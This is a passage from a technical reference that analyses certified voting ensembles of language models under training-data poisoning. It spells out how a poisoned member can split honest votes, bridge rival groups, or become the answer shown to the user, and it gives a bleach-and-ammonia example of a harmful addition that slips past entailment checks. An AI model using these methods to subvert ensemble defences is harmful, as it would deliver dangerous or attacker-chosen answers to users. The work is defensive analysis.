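| Delete mailbox | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Deletion wins only after the fifth move, so the vote is certified against four changes. In general, if the target starts with *t* votes and the attacker moves *r* votes to it, the target ends with *t* + *r*, and every rival must have at most *t* + *r* − 1. The attack succeeds if bringing all rivals down to that limit requires removing no more than *r* votes. With four moves, the limit is 4, and the attacker would have to remove 4 + 3 = 7 votes. With five moves, the limit is 5, and removing 3 + 2 = 5 votes is enough.

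Comparing deletion only with the leading tool would certify three changes, since the margin between them is 8 − 1 = 7. The algorithm certifies four because the attacker also has to keep "Create draft" from winning. Under the ordinary rule, this vote has no protection because one member switching from "Send email" to "Create draft" changes the winner, even though most users would mind that much less than losing their mailbox.

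### Certified tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling experiment is the best example of this view. An AI agent often acts by calling a tool, such as a search engine or a payment service, through a standard interface. The tool's name already serves as a class label, and reading it from the call requires no judgement about meaning.

The experiment divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. A copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open language model, was fine-tuned on each shard. The ensemble of these copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Every other valid call counted as harmful, so the certificate covers a switch to any of them.

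The median certified radius was 249, so for a typical request an attacker would have to poison about 0.5% of the training data. Under the margin rule, 249 is also the largest radius possible with 500 votes, which means the members must have been unanimous or very nearly unanimous in at least half of the test cases. That much agreement is remarkable for models trained on only 100 examples each, though some of it may come from their shared base model, which the certificate does not cover.

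Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Enough parallel hardware would bring the time back down. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

A large certificate is not evidence that the answer is correct, because a model can repeat the same error across most of its samples, and a vote would certify that error as strongly as a correct answer. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) sampled six programs per problem from each of two language models. They looked at problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong. On 31% of these problems for one model and 49% for the other, five or more programs shared the same wrong behaviour.

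### The right class with the wrong text

A certificate for a class does not protect the text of the answers in it. When measuring accuracy, Ghitu and Wicker count a call as correct if it names the right tool, whatever the arguments. If the class is only the tool's name, a payment to the attacker's account is in the same class as a payment to the client. The developer can include the recipient and amount in the class, but honest members then have to agree on those as well.

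When the class name is itself the answer, as with "Mount Everest", the system can show the name and discard the members' text, but when the answer is a computer program, it has to return one member's text. The system can group programs that produce the same outputs on a fixed set of tests, but a harmful program can match harmless ones on every test. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) gives the probability that *m* random tests all miss a difference between two programs as (1 − δ)^*m*, where δ is the share of inputs on which the programs differ. With 300 tests, a difference on 1% of inputs is missed about 5% of the time, and a backdoor that responds to one input in a million is missed 99.97% of the time.

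Such a class can contain unsafe code even without an attacker. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six leading coding agents on 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of each agent's results passed the functional tests, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks. A poisoned program that works therefore may not stand out from the honest ones. Certifying the class also does not prevent a malicious answer in it from being the one the user sees.

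### Questions with no list of classes

A fixed function needs a rule that puts equivalent answers in the same class, but it doesn't need a list of classes in advance. For programs, Wei and colleagues use each program's outputs on the test inputs as its class, so new classes can appear and no program's class depends on another's. The test inputs must come from a source the attacker cannot influence.

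Even for programs, exact matching of outputs can be too strict. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, call it brittle because valid programs that differ on a single edge case end up in different classes. They instead score each program by how many of its outputs match those of the other programs. This gives partial credit, but a program's score then depends on the other programs, so the fixed-function proof no longer applies.

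Prose answers cannot be run the way code can. *PoTRE* (2026) used exact string matching for two benchmarks with structured outputs. For free-form finance questions, it had a language model read all 16 answers together and name the most common one. The model ran at temperature zero, but that does not make the vote safe, because one poisoned answer may change how the model counts all the others.

A model that read one answer at a time and reduced it to a short label could meet all three conditions, and the program could then count identical labels. This should work for a question about the highest mountain, where "Mount Everest" is the obvious label. It is much less promising for a page of investment advice, since the model may label two equivalent answers differently by picking out different points. Asking members for a stricter format may help, but if equivalent answers still get different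 labels, the certificates remain true and cover few changes or none. Comparing the answers with one another can recover some of the votes lost this way, but it lets a poisoned answer affect the honest ones again.

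## How a poisoned answer can split the honest votes

According to the opposing view, an attacker can also target the clusterer, because one answer can change how the others are grouped. A proof that treats the groups as fixed labels would therefore not apply to the real vote.

Earlier work on clustering images and other numerical data found this kind of influence. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) describes "spill-over" samples, which the attacker never touches but which land in the wrong cluster because the attacker altered a different sample. In a vote over free text, the honest answers are the untouched samples. The paper proves that spill-over samples exist for k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020), altering a single image of a handwritten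 digit caused a hierarchical clustering method to misplace others.

### One poisoned answer against a margin of three

The calculations in this section are original to this reference. Unless stated otherwise, they assume the following:

- The pairwise test makes no mistakes on honest answers. Any two answers that mean A match, any two that mean B match, and no A answer matches a B answer.
- The program clusters greedily by the first-member rule and takes the members in a fixed order that the attacker knows.
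- The attacker knows the honest answers and can give a corrupted member a text that matches any chosen set of honest A answers and nothing else.
- B wins only if its group is strictly larger than every group of A answers.

Assuming that the test makes no mistakes favours the defender, since every real test makes some, while letting a text match any chosen set of answers favours the attacker. Experiments are needed to find out whether anyone can write such texts. But a certificate covers every possible text, so it has to allow for them until someone shows that they cannot exist.

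Suppose 13 members vote, eight for A and five for B. The margin is three, so if the votes were labels, no single change could alter the winner. The attacker corrupts one A member and makes it submit a text that matches three of the seven remaining A answers.

1. The program takes the poisoned answer first, and it opens a group.
2. The three honest A answers that match it join that group, which now has four members.
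3. The other four honest A answers do not match it. The earliest of them opens a second group and the rest join, which makes another four.
4. The five B answers form a group of five, and B wins.

No honest member has changed a word. Seven of the 12 honest members still answer A, and B wins with five votes.

The poisoned answer has to come before the honest A answers, but it can come after the B answers. In any fixed order, the attacker can achieve this by corrupting the earliest member that would have answered A. Levine and Feizi's hash function assigns a training example to a shard by its content alone, so an attacker who knows the function can reword the poisoned example until it is assigned to that member's shard. With 13 shards, this takes about 13 attempts on average.

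The other greedy rules do not stop the attack. If an answer has to match every member of a group, the same poisoned text produces the same groups. If it has to match any one member, the attacker targets the last three honest A answers in the order. By then the first four have formed their own group, and the last three join the poisoned answer because the program tries the poisoned answer's group first.

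Recent systems group answers this way, although they were not built for voting under attack. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), the earliest ungrouped response becomes the seed of a group, and every remaining response whose embedding is close enough to the seed joins it. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, group answers in the same way but test for mutual entailment, to look for models that give suspiciously uniform answers on sensitive topics. They argue that taking the answers one by one is harmless because sameness of meaning is transitive. The attack works by making the test's results intransitive. The poisoned answer matches one honest answer, and that answer matches a second honest answer, but the poisoned answer does not match the second.

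Small details of the program change which honest answers the poisoned one should match. Min and colleagues write that an answer never changes groups, but their printed pseudocode does not check whether an answer is already in a group, so a later group can take members from an earlier one. If the program ran as printed, the first honest A answer outside the poisoned group would pull any matched answers that come after it into its own group. The attacker can prevent this by making the poisoned answer match the first three honest A answers in the order, which again gives four, four and five.

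### Why larger ensembles can lose more

With more corrupted members, the attacker can make more groups. Let A have *a* votes and B have *b* before the attack, and let the attacker corrupt k of the A members. Their answers come first, each matches its own set of honest A answers, and none matches another poisoned answer. The *a* answers on A's side, honest and poisoned, now form up to k + 1 groups. B wins if each of them has at most *b* − 1 members, and the attacker can arrange this whenever

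*a* ≤ (k + 1)(*b* − 1).

With one corrupted member and eight votes against five, the right-hand side is 2 × 4 = 8, so the attack just succeeds. With two corrupted members it is 3 × 4 = 12, so B can overcome a vote of 12 to 5. Each poisoned answer draws three honest answers into its group, the remaining four honest answers form a third group, and B wins with five votes against four in each of the other groups. If the votes had been counted as labels, a margin of seven would have been safe against three changes.

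The label rule compares A's lead with twice the budget, whereas this condition compares A's votes with a multiple of B's. Even a large lead can therefore fail to protect A. If an ensemble of 101 members votes 66 to 35, one poisoned answer can split A's side into two groups of 33, both smaller than B's.

When B starts with few votes, the attacker does better by dividing the work. If *j* of the corrupted members split A's votes and the other k − *j* vote for B, B wins when

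*a* ≤ (k − *j*) + (*j* + 1)(*b* + k − *j* − 1).

The table gives the smallest number of corrupted members with which B can win, choosing the best *j* each time.

| Members | Vote before the attack | Corrupted members needed if votes are labels | Corrupted members needed with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8 to 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 13 | 13 to 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 17 | 12 to 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 101 | 66 to 35 | 16 | 1 |
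| 101 | 101 to 0 | 51 | 19 |

In the last row, 11 corrupted members vote for B and eight others divide the remaining 90 answers into nine groups of ten. For a unanimous ensemble, the number of corrupted members the attacker needs grows roughly as twice the square root of the ensemble's size, instead of as half its size. These figures are upper limits because they leave out poisoned answers that match both A and B, which would merge groups as well as split them.

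### Random order as a defence

A program can shuffle the answers after the members have written them, so that the attacker can't control their order. In the vote of eight to five, if an honest A answer comes before the poisoned one, it opens a group that every other honest A answer matches and joins, and A gets at least seven votes against B's five. The attack therefore works only if the poisoned answer precedes all seven honest A answers. Each of those eight answers is equally likely to come first, so the chance is 1 in 8. In the vote of 12 to 5, one poisoned answer has to come first among the 12 on A's side, and the other has to precede the seven honest A answers that don't match the first poisoned answer. The chance falls to 2/12 × 1/8, or 1 in 48.

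An ordinary certificate would still be false here, because this attacker changes the winner in one order out of eight, so any guarantee has to be probabilistic. Someone who asks the question five times, reshuffling each time, has a 49% chance of getting B at least once. Rezaei and colleagues also mention probabilistic certificates for label votes, in ensembles that divide up the training data at random. Shuffling once and keeping the order doesn't help either, since an attacker who learns that order can attack as if there had been no shuffle.

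A's group wins with probability at least 1 − k/*a* if the honest answers have only two meanings, the test makes no mistakes on them, and the margin is at least 2k + 1. When an honest A answer precedes all the poisoned ones, every honest A answer joins the same group, whatever the poisoned texts contain. That group has at least *a* − k votes and no other group can have more than *b* + k, so it wins. An honest A answer precedes all the poisoned ones with probability (*a* − k)/*a* if the k corrupted members all came from A's side, and with higher probability if some came from B's side. In the example, the lower limit is 7/8.

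This limit is always above one half, since a margin of 2k + 1 makes *a* larger than 2k. A program can therefore group the same 13 answers in many random orders and record how often each answer ends up in the winning group. Across all possible orders, every honest A answer is in that group more than half the time and every honest B answer less than half. The additional orders take little extra computation, because the program can store the pairwise verdicts and reuse them. Against splitting, this method recovers the full label certificate if the program calculates the shares over all orders, and recovers it up to a small sampling error if it uses a random sample. The poisoned text may still be in the winning group as often as the honest A answers.

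The assumption that honest answers match each other does not always hold. In the earlier vote on the height of Everest, honest answers of 8,849 and roughly 8,900 metres did not match, and even without an attack the right height won outright in only one in eight orderings of the answers. The order may matter less on ordinary answers. When Bouchard and colleagues shuffled the order of programs written by language models, the confidence scores from any two runs had a correlation of at least 0.83.

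This random-order procedure is called Pivot, and it is a method for correlation clustering, the problem of finding groups that contradict as few pairwise verdicts as possible. *Correlation Clustering Beyond the Pivot Algorithm* (2024) describes Pivot as giving every item a random rank and repeatedly making the lowest-ranked remaining item the centre of a new group. Ailon, Charikar and Newman proved in 2008 that the expected number of verdicts Pivot contradicts is at most three times the minimum, as *Single-Pass Pivot Algorithm for Correlation Clustering. Keep it simple!* (2023) recounts.

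That guarantee holds in the example but does not protect A. The best possible grouping puts the poisoned answer on its own and contradicts three verdicts. Pivot contradicts 4.5 on average, well below the limit of nine, but in one of every eight orders it contradicts 12 and B wins.

### Splitting a chain

Order is irrelevant to connected-component clustering, which follows chains of links. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that answer questions about images, groups answers this way. When links depend only on the two texts, a poisoned answer cannot separate two honest answers that match each other, because an additional text can add links but not remove any. (This fails for the version by Gautam and colleagues that also links nearest neighbours, since a new text can push an honest one off another's list.)

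The attacker can still remove the answer that links a chain of others. Suppose 11 members give the height of Everest. Three write "8,849 metres", one "about 8,850 metres" and three "roughly 8,900 metres", while four give K2's height, 8,611 metres. If the test links the 8,850 answer to the other six but never links an 8,849 answer to an 8,900 answer, the Everest answers form two overlapping sets of four that share one member. All seven are in one component, which leads by seven votes to four. A label vote with that margin would be safe against one change.

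The attacker corrupts the member that wrote "about 8,850 metres". The Everest answers then split into two clusters of three, and K2's height wins with four votes.

This attack takes no writing skill, because the attacker can use any nonsense that matches no other answer. Unlike the earlier attack, it depends on weak links among the honest answers, so a developer can check for the weakness directly. If the attacker can change k answers, the developer's program removes each possible set of k answers from the leading group in turn and checks whether the rest stay connected. If they always do, the attacker can remove at most k votes from the group and cannot split the rest, though merging groups is still possible.

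### Vote splitting in elections

Vote splitting is an old problem in elections. When the economist Nicolaus Tideman was 12, he ran for class treasurer against a girl called Michelle. He also nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Tideman (1987) used this story in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* to introduce a formal test for voting rules. A set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two of them or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone from the ballot never changes whether a clone wins or, when an outsider wins, which outsider it is.

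Plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes wins, fails the independence-of-clones test. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), a candidate who leads by 62 votes to 38 loses when a clone enters and splits the 62 into 34 and 28. A vote over groups of answers is also a plurality vote, and two groups that both mean A are in effect clones. In an ensemble of 100, one poisoned answer that drew 27 honest ones into its group would produce the same 34-28-38 split, and A would lose.

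Tideman showed that the alternative vote, also known as instant-runoff voting, is independent of clones. Voters rank the candidates, and the rule eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of those ballots to its next choice. When a clone is eliminated, its votes go to the remaining clones, so splitting the vote among them doesn't hurt the group. An ensemble whose members each write one answer can't use this rule without also collecting rankings.

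The rule's guarantee also depends on the clones being perfect, meaning that no voter ranks another candidate between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) shows that with four or more candidates, the alternative vote and two other clone-proof rules, Ranked Pairs and Schulze, all lose this guarantee when some voters do rank someone in between, however small their share. The three rules also fail a weaker requirement, that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the result. With three candidates, the alternative vote meets the weaker requirement if at most a third of the voters rank the other candidate between the near-clones and the election has a single winner.

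One of Delemazure's datasets, which is close to the present problem, contains 2,581 votes in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Of these votes, 36.5% included a pair of perfect clones. With perfect clones, the alternative vote passed the test every time and plurality passed in 91% of cases. When one of the five voters ranked another statement between the two, the alternative vote passed in 85% of cases and plurality in 73%. Clone-proof rules are less prone to vote splitting in practice, but a pass rate is not enough to certify a result.

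### A run-off between the two largest groups

A defender could add a second round of voting after the answers are grouped, as in the Run-Off Election of Rezaei and colleagues. That round requires scores, which a written answer does not include, but the language model that wrote it can compute how probable any given text is as a reply to the question. The program could therefore show every member one text from each of the two largest groups and count which text each member assigns the higher probability, without using the clusterer again.

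Ghitu and Wicker tested run-offs on votes over single tokens, where every member already scores every option. They used 20 shards and three small models. The table gives the share of prompts for which no attacker within the budget could change the first token of the response.

| Model | Vote | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Plurality | 95% | 70% | 46% |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 96% | 62% |
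| Gemma2-2B | Plurality | 86% | 45% | 10% |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 91% | 42% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Plurality | 92% | 67% | 23% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 95% | 54% |

The run-off also lengthened the opening stretch of text that they could certify. At a budget of three changes, that stretch more than doubled for all three models, for instance from 2.8 to 6.6 tokens for OLMo-1B. These gains are far larger than the best that Rezaei and colleagues report for the same kind of ensemble on three image datasets, which are 3 to 5 percentage points. A likely reason is that members choosing among tens of thousands of tokens scatter their votes more widely, and a run-off uses those scattered votes. This is encouraging for free text, where votes also scatter, but tokens come from a fixed list, so nobody could split the first round of these votes.

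For free text, the run-off protects A from a split vote whenever an honest A answer reaches the final and every honest A member finds it more probable than the B text. In the vote of eight to five, B gets five votes in the first round after the attack and the two A groups get four each, so one A group reaches the final against B. There, the seven honest A members win seven to six against the five B members and the poisoned one. In general, A has at least *a* − k votes in the final and B has at most *b* + k, so the original margin rule applies again, however badly the attacker split the first round.

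A member may not always give its highest rating to the text that agrees with its own answer. A long text usually has a lower probability than a short one, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a factor below one. A member that answered "Everest" at length might rate "K2" above another member's full sentence about Everest. Averaging over tokens reduces this effect but may not remove it. The A finalist may also be the poisoned answer itself if the program puts forward each group's earliest answer.

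The run-off cannot help if splitting keeps A out of the final, which requires two rivals that each have more votes than any part of A's split vote. Suppose 18 members give A eight votes and B and C five each. One poisoned answer splits A's votes into two groups of four, so the final is between B and C. With k corrupted members, the attacker can do this whenever *a* ≤ (k + 1)(*c* − 1), where *a* is the number of votes for A and *c* is the number for the third-placed answer. If the third-placed answer has few votes, corrupted members must first add to them, so the run-off protects A best when the honest members are divided between only two answers.

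Rezaei and colleagues account for A's early elimination in their certificate, but they count votes as labels. In their calculation, each corrupted member switches from A to one of the two rivals, which reduces A's lead over that rival by two and over the other by one. If A has eight votes and each rival has five, eliminating A this way takes two corrupted members if A loses ties and three if it wins them, whereas splitting A's votes takes one.

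Eliminating one group at a time, as the alternative vote does, would fix this example. One of the A groups is eliminated first, its honest members' votes move to the other A text, and A then has at least seven votes and stays in. A simpler run-off rule probably would not fix it. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved that, in a broad family of run-off rules, only the single transferable vote (which is the alternative vote when there is one winner) satisfies an independence-of-clones condition.

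Even this rule offers no general guarantee under poisoning. The two A texts are at best approximate clones, because the corrupted member can rank one first and the other last. The example also has four groups, enough for Delemazure's negative result to apply. A developer would therefore have to calculate separately for each vote how many changes it can withstand. Rezaei and colleagues name two obstacles to holding more than two rounds, this calculation and the possibility that members' scores may be too unreliable to decide the rounds.

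## How a malicious answer can enter the winning group

Besides splitting the honest votes, a poisoned answer can merge answers with different meanings into one group. An attacker can use this to combine losing answers into a winning group, or to add a malicious answer to the group that is already winning, where it may be chosen as the text the user reads.

The calculations here are also original to this reference. They again assume that the pairwise test makes no mistakes on honest answers and, unless stated otherwise, that a poisoned text can match any honest answers the attacker chooses.

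### Bridging two losing groups

Suppose 12 members are asked to name the highest mountain on Earth. Six say Everest, three say K2 and three say Broad Peak. If the votes were labels, changing one vote couldn't overcome Everest's lead of three. But this program links two answers if either one entails the other, and it groups all answers connected by a chain of links. The attacker corrupts one Everest member and makes it answer "a peak in the Karakoram", the range that contains both K2 and Broad Peak. Both of those answers entail the new one, so the three answers form a group with seven votes, which beats Everest's remaining five.

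1. The five honest Everest answers match one another and nothing else, since Everest is in the Himalayas.
2. "K2" entails "a peak in the Karakoram", and so does "Broad Peak". All six of those answers therefore link to the vague one.
3. The vague answer joins the two groups of three into one group of seven, which beats Everest by seven to five.

Every verdict in this example was correct. If the test required mutual entailment, the vague answer should match neither the K2 answers nor the Broad Peak answers, because it does not entail "K2" or "Broad Peak". The attacker would then need two wrong verdicts, one matching it to any K2 answer and one matching it to any Broad Peak answer, since one link on each side is enough.

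In a label vote, A only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, but bridges can merge all of A's rivals into one group. A is then sure to be in the largest group after k changes only if it leads all the other answers combined by at least 2k + 1. In the earlier vote with eight for Everest, three for K2, one for Kilimanjaro and one for Mont Blanc, Everest's lead is 8 − 5 = 3, so the result is certified against one change instead of two.

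The largest group may contain more than one meaning. A corrupted member that would have answered "Everest" could instead write "a mountain in Asia", which links seven honest Everest answers and three K2 answers into a group of 11. If the program shows a random answer from that group, the user has a 3 in 11 chance of seeing "K2", although the attacker has written nothing false.

Bridging is older than voting over language models' answers. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, credit the idea to Dutrisac and Skillicorn and test it on single linkage, a form of hierarchical clustering. Its groups at a given radius are connected components (*Statistical analysis of a hierarchical clustering algorithm with outliers*, 2022). In their test on images of handwritten 0s, 1s and 6s, the first attack images resembled two digits at once, much as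 "a peak in the Karakoram" covers two mountains. Random images were ineffective because each ended up in its own group.

An attacker can find where to place a bridge between groups with little searching. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2018) considers only the shortest connections between groups, so k groups give only k − 1 candidate positions. Writing an answer that falls at the chosen position may be much harder.

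Ahmed and Elafifi's method can merge two groups even without a bridging answer between them. It cuts at the widest gap between successive merge distances, because a fixed distance that suited one prompt was wrong for the next. Suppose answers with the same meaning merge at distances of up to 0.1, and two groups with different meanings merge at 0.4. The widest gap is between 0.1 and 0.4, so the method keeps the meanings apart. If one corrupted member writes nonsense at a distance of about 1 from every other answer, the widest gap is between 0.4 and 1. The method then cuts at 0.7, halfway across that gap, and puts both meanings in one group.

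### Chains and centres

A chain of short links can join answers that are far apart in meaning. Xu and colleagues found this weakness in their own program for committees of AI agents. Their definition of an acceptable group requires a centre, a member whose embedding is within a fixed angle *t* of every other member's, but their code checked only that links of at most *t* connected the members.

They prove that two answers in a connected group of *j* can be up to (*j* − 1)*t* apart, to a maximum of 180 degrees. In a group with a centre, two answers can be at most 2*t* apart, because each is within *t* of the centre. With their setting of about 37 degrees, a group with a centre spans at most 74 degrees, whatever its size. A connected group of five can span 149 degrees, and with six or more answers the bound reaches 180 degrees and no longer limits the spread.

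The two conditions first differ in chains of four answers, where each inner answer may be 2*t* from the far end. Xu and colleagues state that the conditions differ from three answers upwards, but in a chain of three the middle answer is always a centre.

Of the 73 groups that Xu and colleagues' program accepted in a benchmark, five were connected but had no centre. The widest group spanned only 55 degrees, well within the limit for groups with a centre, and enforcing the centre test hardly changed the results. Long chains therefore seem to be rare when nobody tries to create them. These results are weak evidence about deliberate chaining, since Xu and colleagues concede that the attacks in their original evaluation could not test the part of the program that compares meanings.

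An attacker with k corrupted members can build a chain across a gap of up to (k + 1)*t*. A cosine threshold of 0.9 makes *t* about 26 degrees, so one poisoned answer can bridge 52 degrees and three can bridge 103.

Requiring a centre limits the chain's length, but it doesn't stop the attack on Everest. "A peak in the Karakoram" matches all six K2 and Broad Peak answers, so it is the centre of the group of seven.

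A stricter version does stop the attack. The program could look for the largest set of answers in which at least k + 1 members, the centres, match all the others. At most k members are corrupted, so at least one centre is honest. With only k centres, the attacker could supply them all. All the honest answers in the set match the honest centre, so they share its meaning. If A had *a* votes and B had *b* before the attack, a set built around B has at most *b* + k members, while the honest A answers form a set of at least *a* − k. The original margin rule therefore protects against both splitting and bridging. A margin of 2k + 1 also ensures that there are at least k + 1 honest A answers to serve as centres.

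In the Everest vote with one corrupted member, the program would need two centres, but the group of seven has only one. The five Everest answers therefore beat either rival, which gets at most four.

This proof depends heavily on the test judging honest answers correctly. If the test missed 10% of true matches, as in the earlier example, each of eight honest answers would match all seven others only 48% of the time, so on average about four would be centres. For budgets above three, the program would usually have to leave out some honest answers to find enough centres among the rest.

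### Taking over the representative

If the test accepts a malicious text as equivalent to the honest majority, the honest answers supply the winning votes, and the attack succeeds if the system picks the malicious text from the winning group. For long answers, this choice may matter more than the vote. Ahmed and Elafifi drew 64 answers per prompt from small models and found that almost all the answers to a typical open-ended prompt fell into one group.

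If all 13 members of an ensemble agree, the label certificate covers up to six changed votes. But an attacker who corrupts one member and makes it return a malicious text that still matches the other answers changes no votes, so the group keeps all 13 members. Whether the user sees the malicious text then depends entirely on how the program chooses the answer that represents the group.

Some systems, such as that of Luo and colleagues, show the user the first answer in the winning group. Kaur and colleagues use the first response from each group to build a list of possible answers. A single poisoned answer is then enough if it comes first in its group, no matter how many votes the group wins by. Luo and colleagues also compare every later answer with the first, so a poisoned first answer determines both which answers join the group and what the user reads.

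Showing the answer in the winning group with the highest probability is no safer if each model assigns the probability of its own answer. A corrupted model can learn to assign its malicious answer a probability close to one, and an honest model rarely assigns a whole sentence a probability that high.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* represents each group by its most frequent response. This protects against a lone attacker if several honest members use identical words. But if every honest member words its answer differently, two corrupted members can make their answer the most frequent by submitting the same text.

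Ahmed and Elafifi display the answer with the highest average similarity to the rest of its group. A single poisoned text is displayed if it is closer to the honest answers than they are to one another. If seven honest answers all have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, a text exactly in the middle would have a similarity of 0.91 to each, so a poisoned text could be some way from the middle and still have the highest average. Two identical poisoned texts among six such honest answers raise each other's average, so they need a similarity of only just over 0.75 to the honest answers.

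Choosing the displayed text at random from the winning group limits the damage, because the chance of showing a poisoned text then equals the poisoned share of the group, which is 1 in 13 here. With k corrupted members and *a* original votes, that share is at most k/*a*, and a margin of 2k + 1 keeps it below one half. This is still a weak guarantee. In the vote of eight to three, which a label certificate protects against two changes, two poisoned texts would give the user a malicious answer a quarter of the time.

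Malicious agents can make up a large share of the winning group when a vote is close. In one round reported by Xu and colleagues, eight honest agents split five to three over a factual claim. Two malicious agents joined the three, tying the vote, and a published tie-breaking rule gave their side the win. Two of the five members of the certified group were malicious, so a random draw from the group would have picked one of them 40% of the time.

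Other systems ask a language model to choose the answer. *D-Mem* (2026) has a judge model look for agreement among three answers and return one of the agreeing answers word for word. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) has a model pick the best text from the majority group for correctness, completeness, reasoning and fit to the task. A capable judge may well notice a dangerous instruction, which none of the mechanical rules can do, but an attacker can write an answer designed to look complete and well reasoned to the judge. *The Six Sigma Agent* argues that voting on groups preserves its theoretical guarantees, but those guarantees cover only which group wins, not which answer the judge picks from it.

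Luo and colleagues' method is also vulnerable because it weights each answer by the model's confidence and by the length of its reasoning relative to the longest in the set. Suppose honest members reason for 100 tokens with a confidence of 0.5, and a corrupted member reasons for 10,000 tokens with a confidence close to 1. The length factor is logarithmic, so each honest answer gets a weight of about 0.25 and the corrupted one gets about 1. One corrupted member then has as much influence as four honest ones, so a certificate that assumes equal votes no longer applies.

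### A right answer with a harmful addition

The easiest way to match an honest answer may be to repeat it and add something harmful. Suppose the question is how to disinfect a kitchen surface, and the honest members answer "use diluted bleach". A poisoned answer could be "use diluted bleach, and mix in ammonia to remove grease". This mixture would produce toxic gas.

A test for mutual entailment should keep the two answers apart, because the short one does not entail the long one. A test that accepts entailment in either direction groups them together. Adding Farquhar and colleagues' check for contradictions does not prevent this, because the honest answer does not mention ammonia and so does not contradict the other answer.

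Averaging the match scores over the group, as Kaur and colleagues do, doesn't help either. The harmful answer really entails every short honest answer, so it scores highly against all of them.

Some clustering methods deliberately ignore details added to an answer. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, tells GPT-5-mini to group answers that express the same core clinical idea even if they differ in "level of detail, or additional explanation". The prompt counts recommendations of the same drug as equivalent, so "paracetamol" and "10 grams of paracetamol at once" could share a group, although the second is a dangerous overdose. A manual check of 50 groups found that the answers in each were similar in meaning, but nobody had planted answers to exploit the rule.

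*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) groups responses to multiple-choice and maths questions by their final answer alone. This is safe if the user sees only the final answer, but not if the program also shows the reasoning from one response in the group.

Harmful text can also escape comparison. Before comparing responses, Ahmed and Elafifi's program truncates any that exceed the embedding model's maximum length, but it returns the chosen response in full. A poisoned answer that copied an honest one up to the cut-off and put a harmful instruction after it would have the same embedding as the honest one.

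Mutual entailment is the obvious defence, but real classifiers sometimes accept pairs they should reject. Kaur and colleagues give two examples in which the method of Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers that differed in meaning. For a question about the nickname "The Old Lady of Threadneedle Street", it put one answer with a different meaning in the "Bank of England" group. For a yes-or-no question about a story, it put three in the "Yes" group. All of these answers were ordinary samples from one model.

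Requiring mutual entailment also splits honest votes. Suppose eight of 13 members recommend diluted bleach and five recommend vinegar. Four of the eight say only "use diluted bleach", two add "wear gloves" and two add "rinse afterwards". Mutual entailment puts them in separate groups of four, two and two, so vinegar wins with five votes without any attack. Linking by one-way entailment keeps all eight together, but it would also admit the answer with ammonia.

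A program can avoid part of this dilemma by using a loose test to count votes and a strict one to choose the representative. It could show a text only if the answers of at least k other members entail it. Together with the text's author, that makes at least k + 1 members, so at least one of them is honest. The text is therefore an honest answer or follows from one, provided the entailment results are correct. "Use diluted bleach" passes because all the other bleach answers entail it, and the version with ammonia fails.

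This still leaves harmful omissions possible. "Use bleach" follows from "use bleach, but never with ammonia", but it leaves out a warning the user may need. *D-Mem*'s prompt includes an instruction to select the shortest answer, which tends to remove additions but also favours omissions.

### What each grouping rule lets through

The table compares the rules under the assumptions above. Each row assumes one poisoned answer, except the last, which holds for up to *k*. The width column applies to embeddings, where matching answers are at most an angle *t* apart and the group has *j* members.

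| A group requires a match with | Can poison split honest votes? | Can poison bridge two meanings? | Greatest possible width | Honest answers a malicious text must match to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first member | Yes | Yes, if it opens the group | 2*t* | The first |
| any member, in order | Yes | Yes, in some orders | (*j* − 1)*t* | Any one |
| all members, in order | Yes | No | *t* | All those already in the group |
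| any member, through a chain of links | No | Yes | (*j* − 1)*t* | Any one |
| one centre | No | Yes, by being the centre | 2*t* | Any one |
| k + 1 centres | No | No | 2*t* | At least two |

The all-members rule blocks bridging and the chain rule blocks splitting, but each allows the other attack. The first-member rule, which Kuhn and colleagues use, allows both, although bridging depends on the order of the answers. In the vote of six, three and three, bridging works only if the vague answer comes before all six K2 and Broad Peak answers, which has a one-in-seven chance in a random order.

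None of the rules keeps out a malicious text that matches every honest answer. Stricter rules only require it to match more of them.

The last row looks best partly because the table assumes that the test never makes errors on honest answers. A real test does, so each additional match a rule requires is another chance to exclude an honest vote.

Tightening the threshold in response to an attack also breaks up honest groups. In their experiment on handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues had the program choose a new threshold after each attack image. They gave it an unrealistic advantage by using whichever threshold came closest to reproducing the grouping from before the attack. With ten attack images added to 990 honest ones, the program still kept the three digits almost entirely separate, but it did so by splitting the images of a single digit into about 34 groups.

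## The view that the clusterer's errors can be bounded

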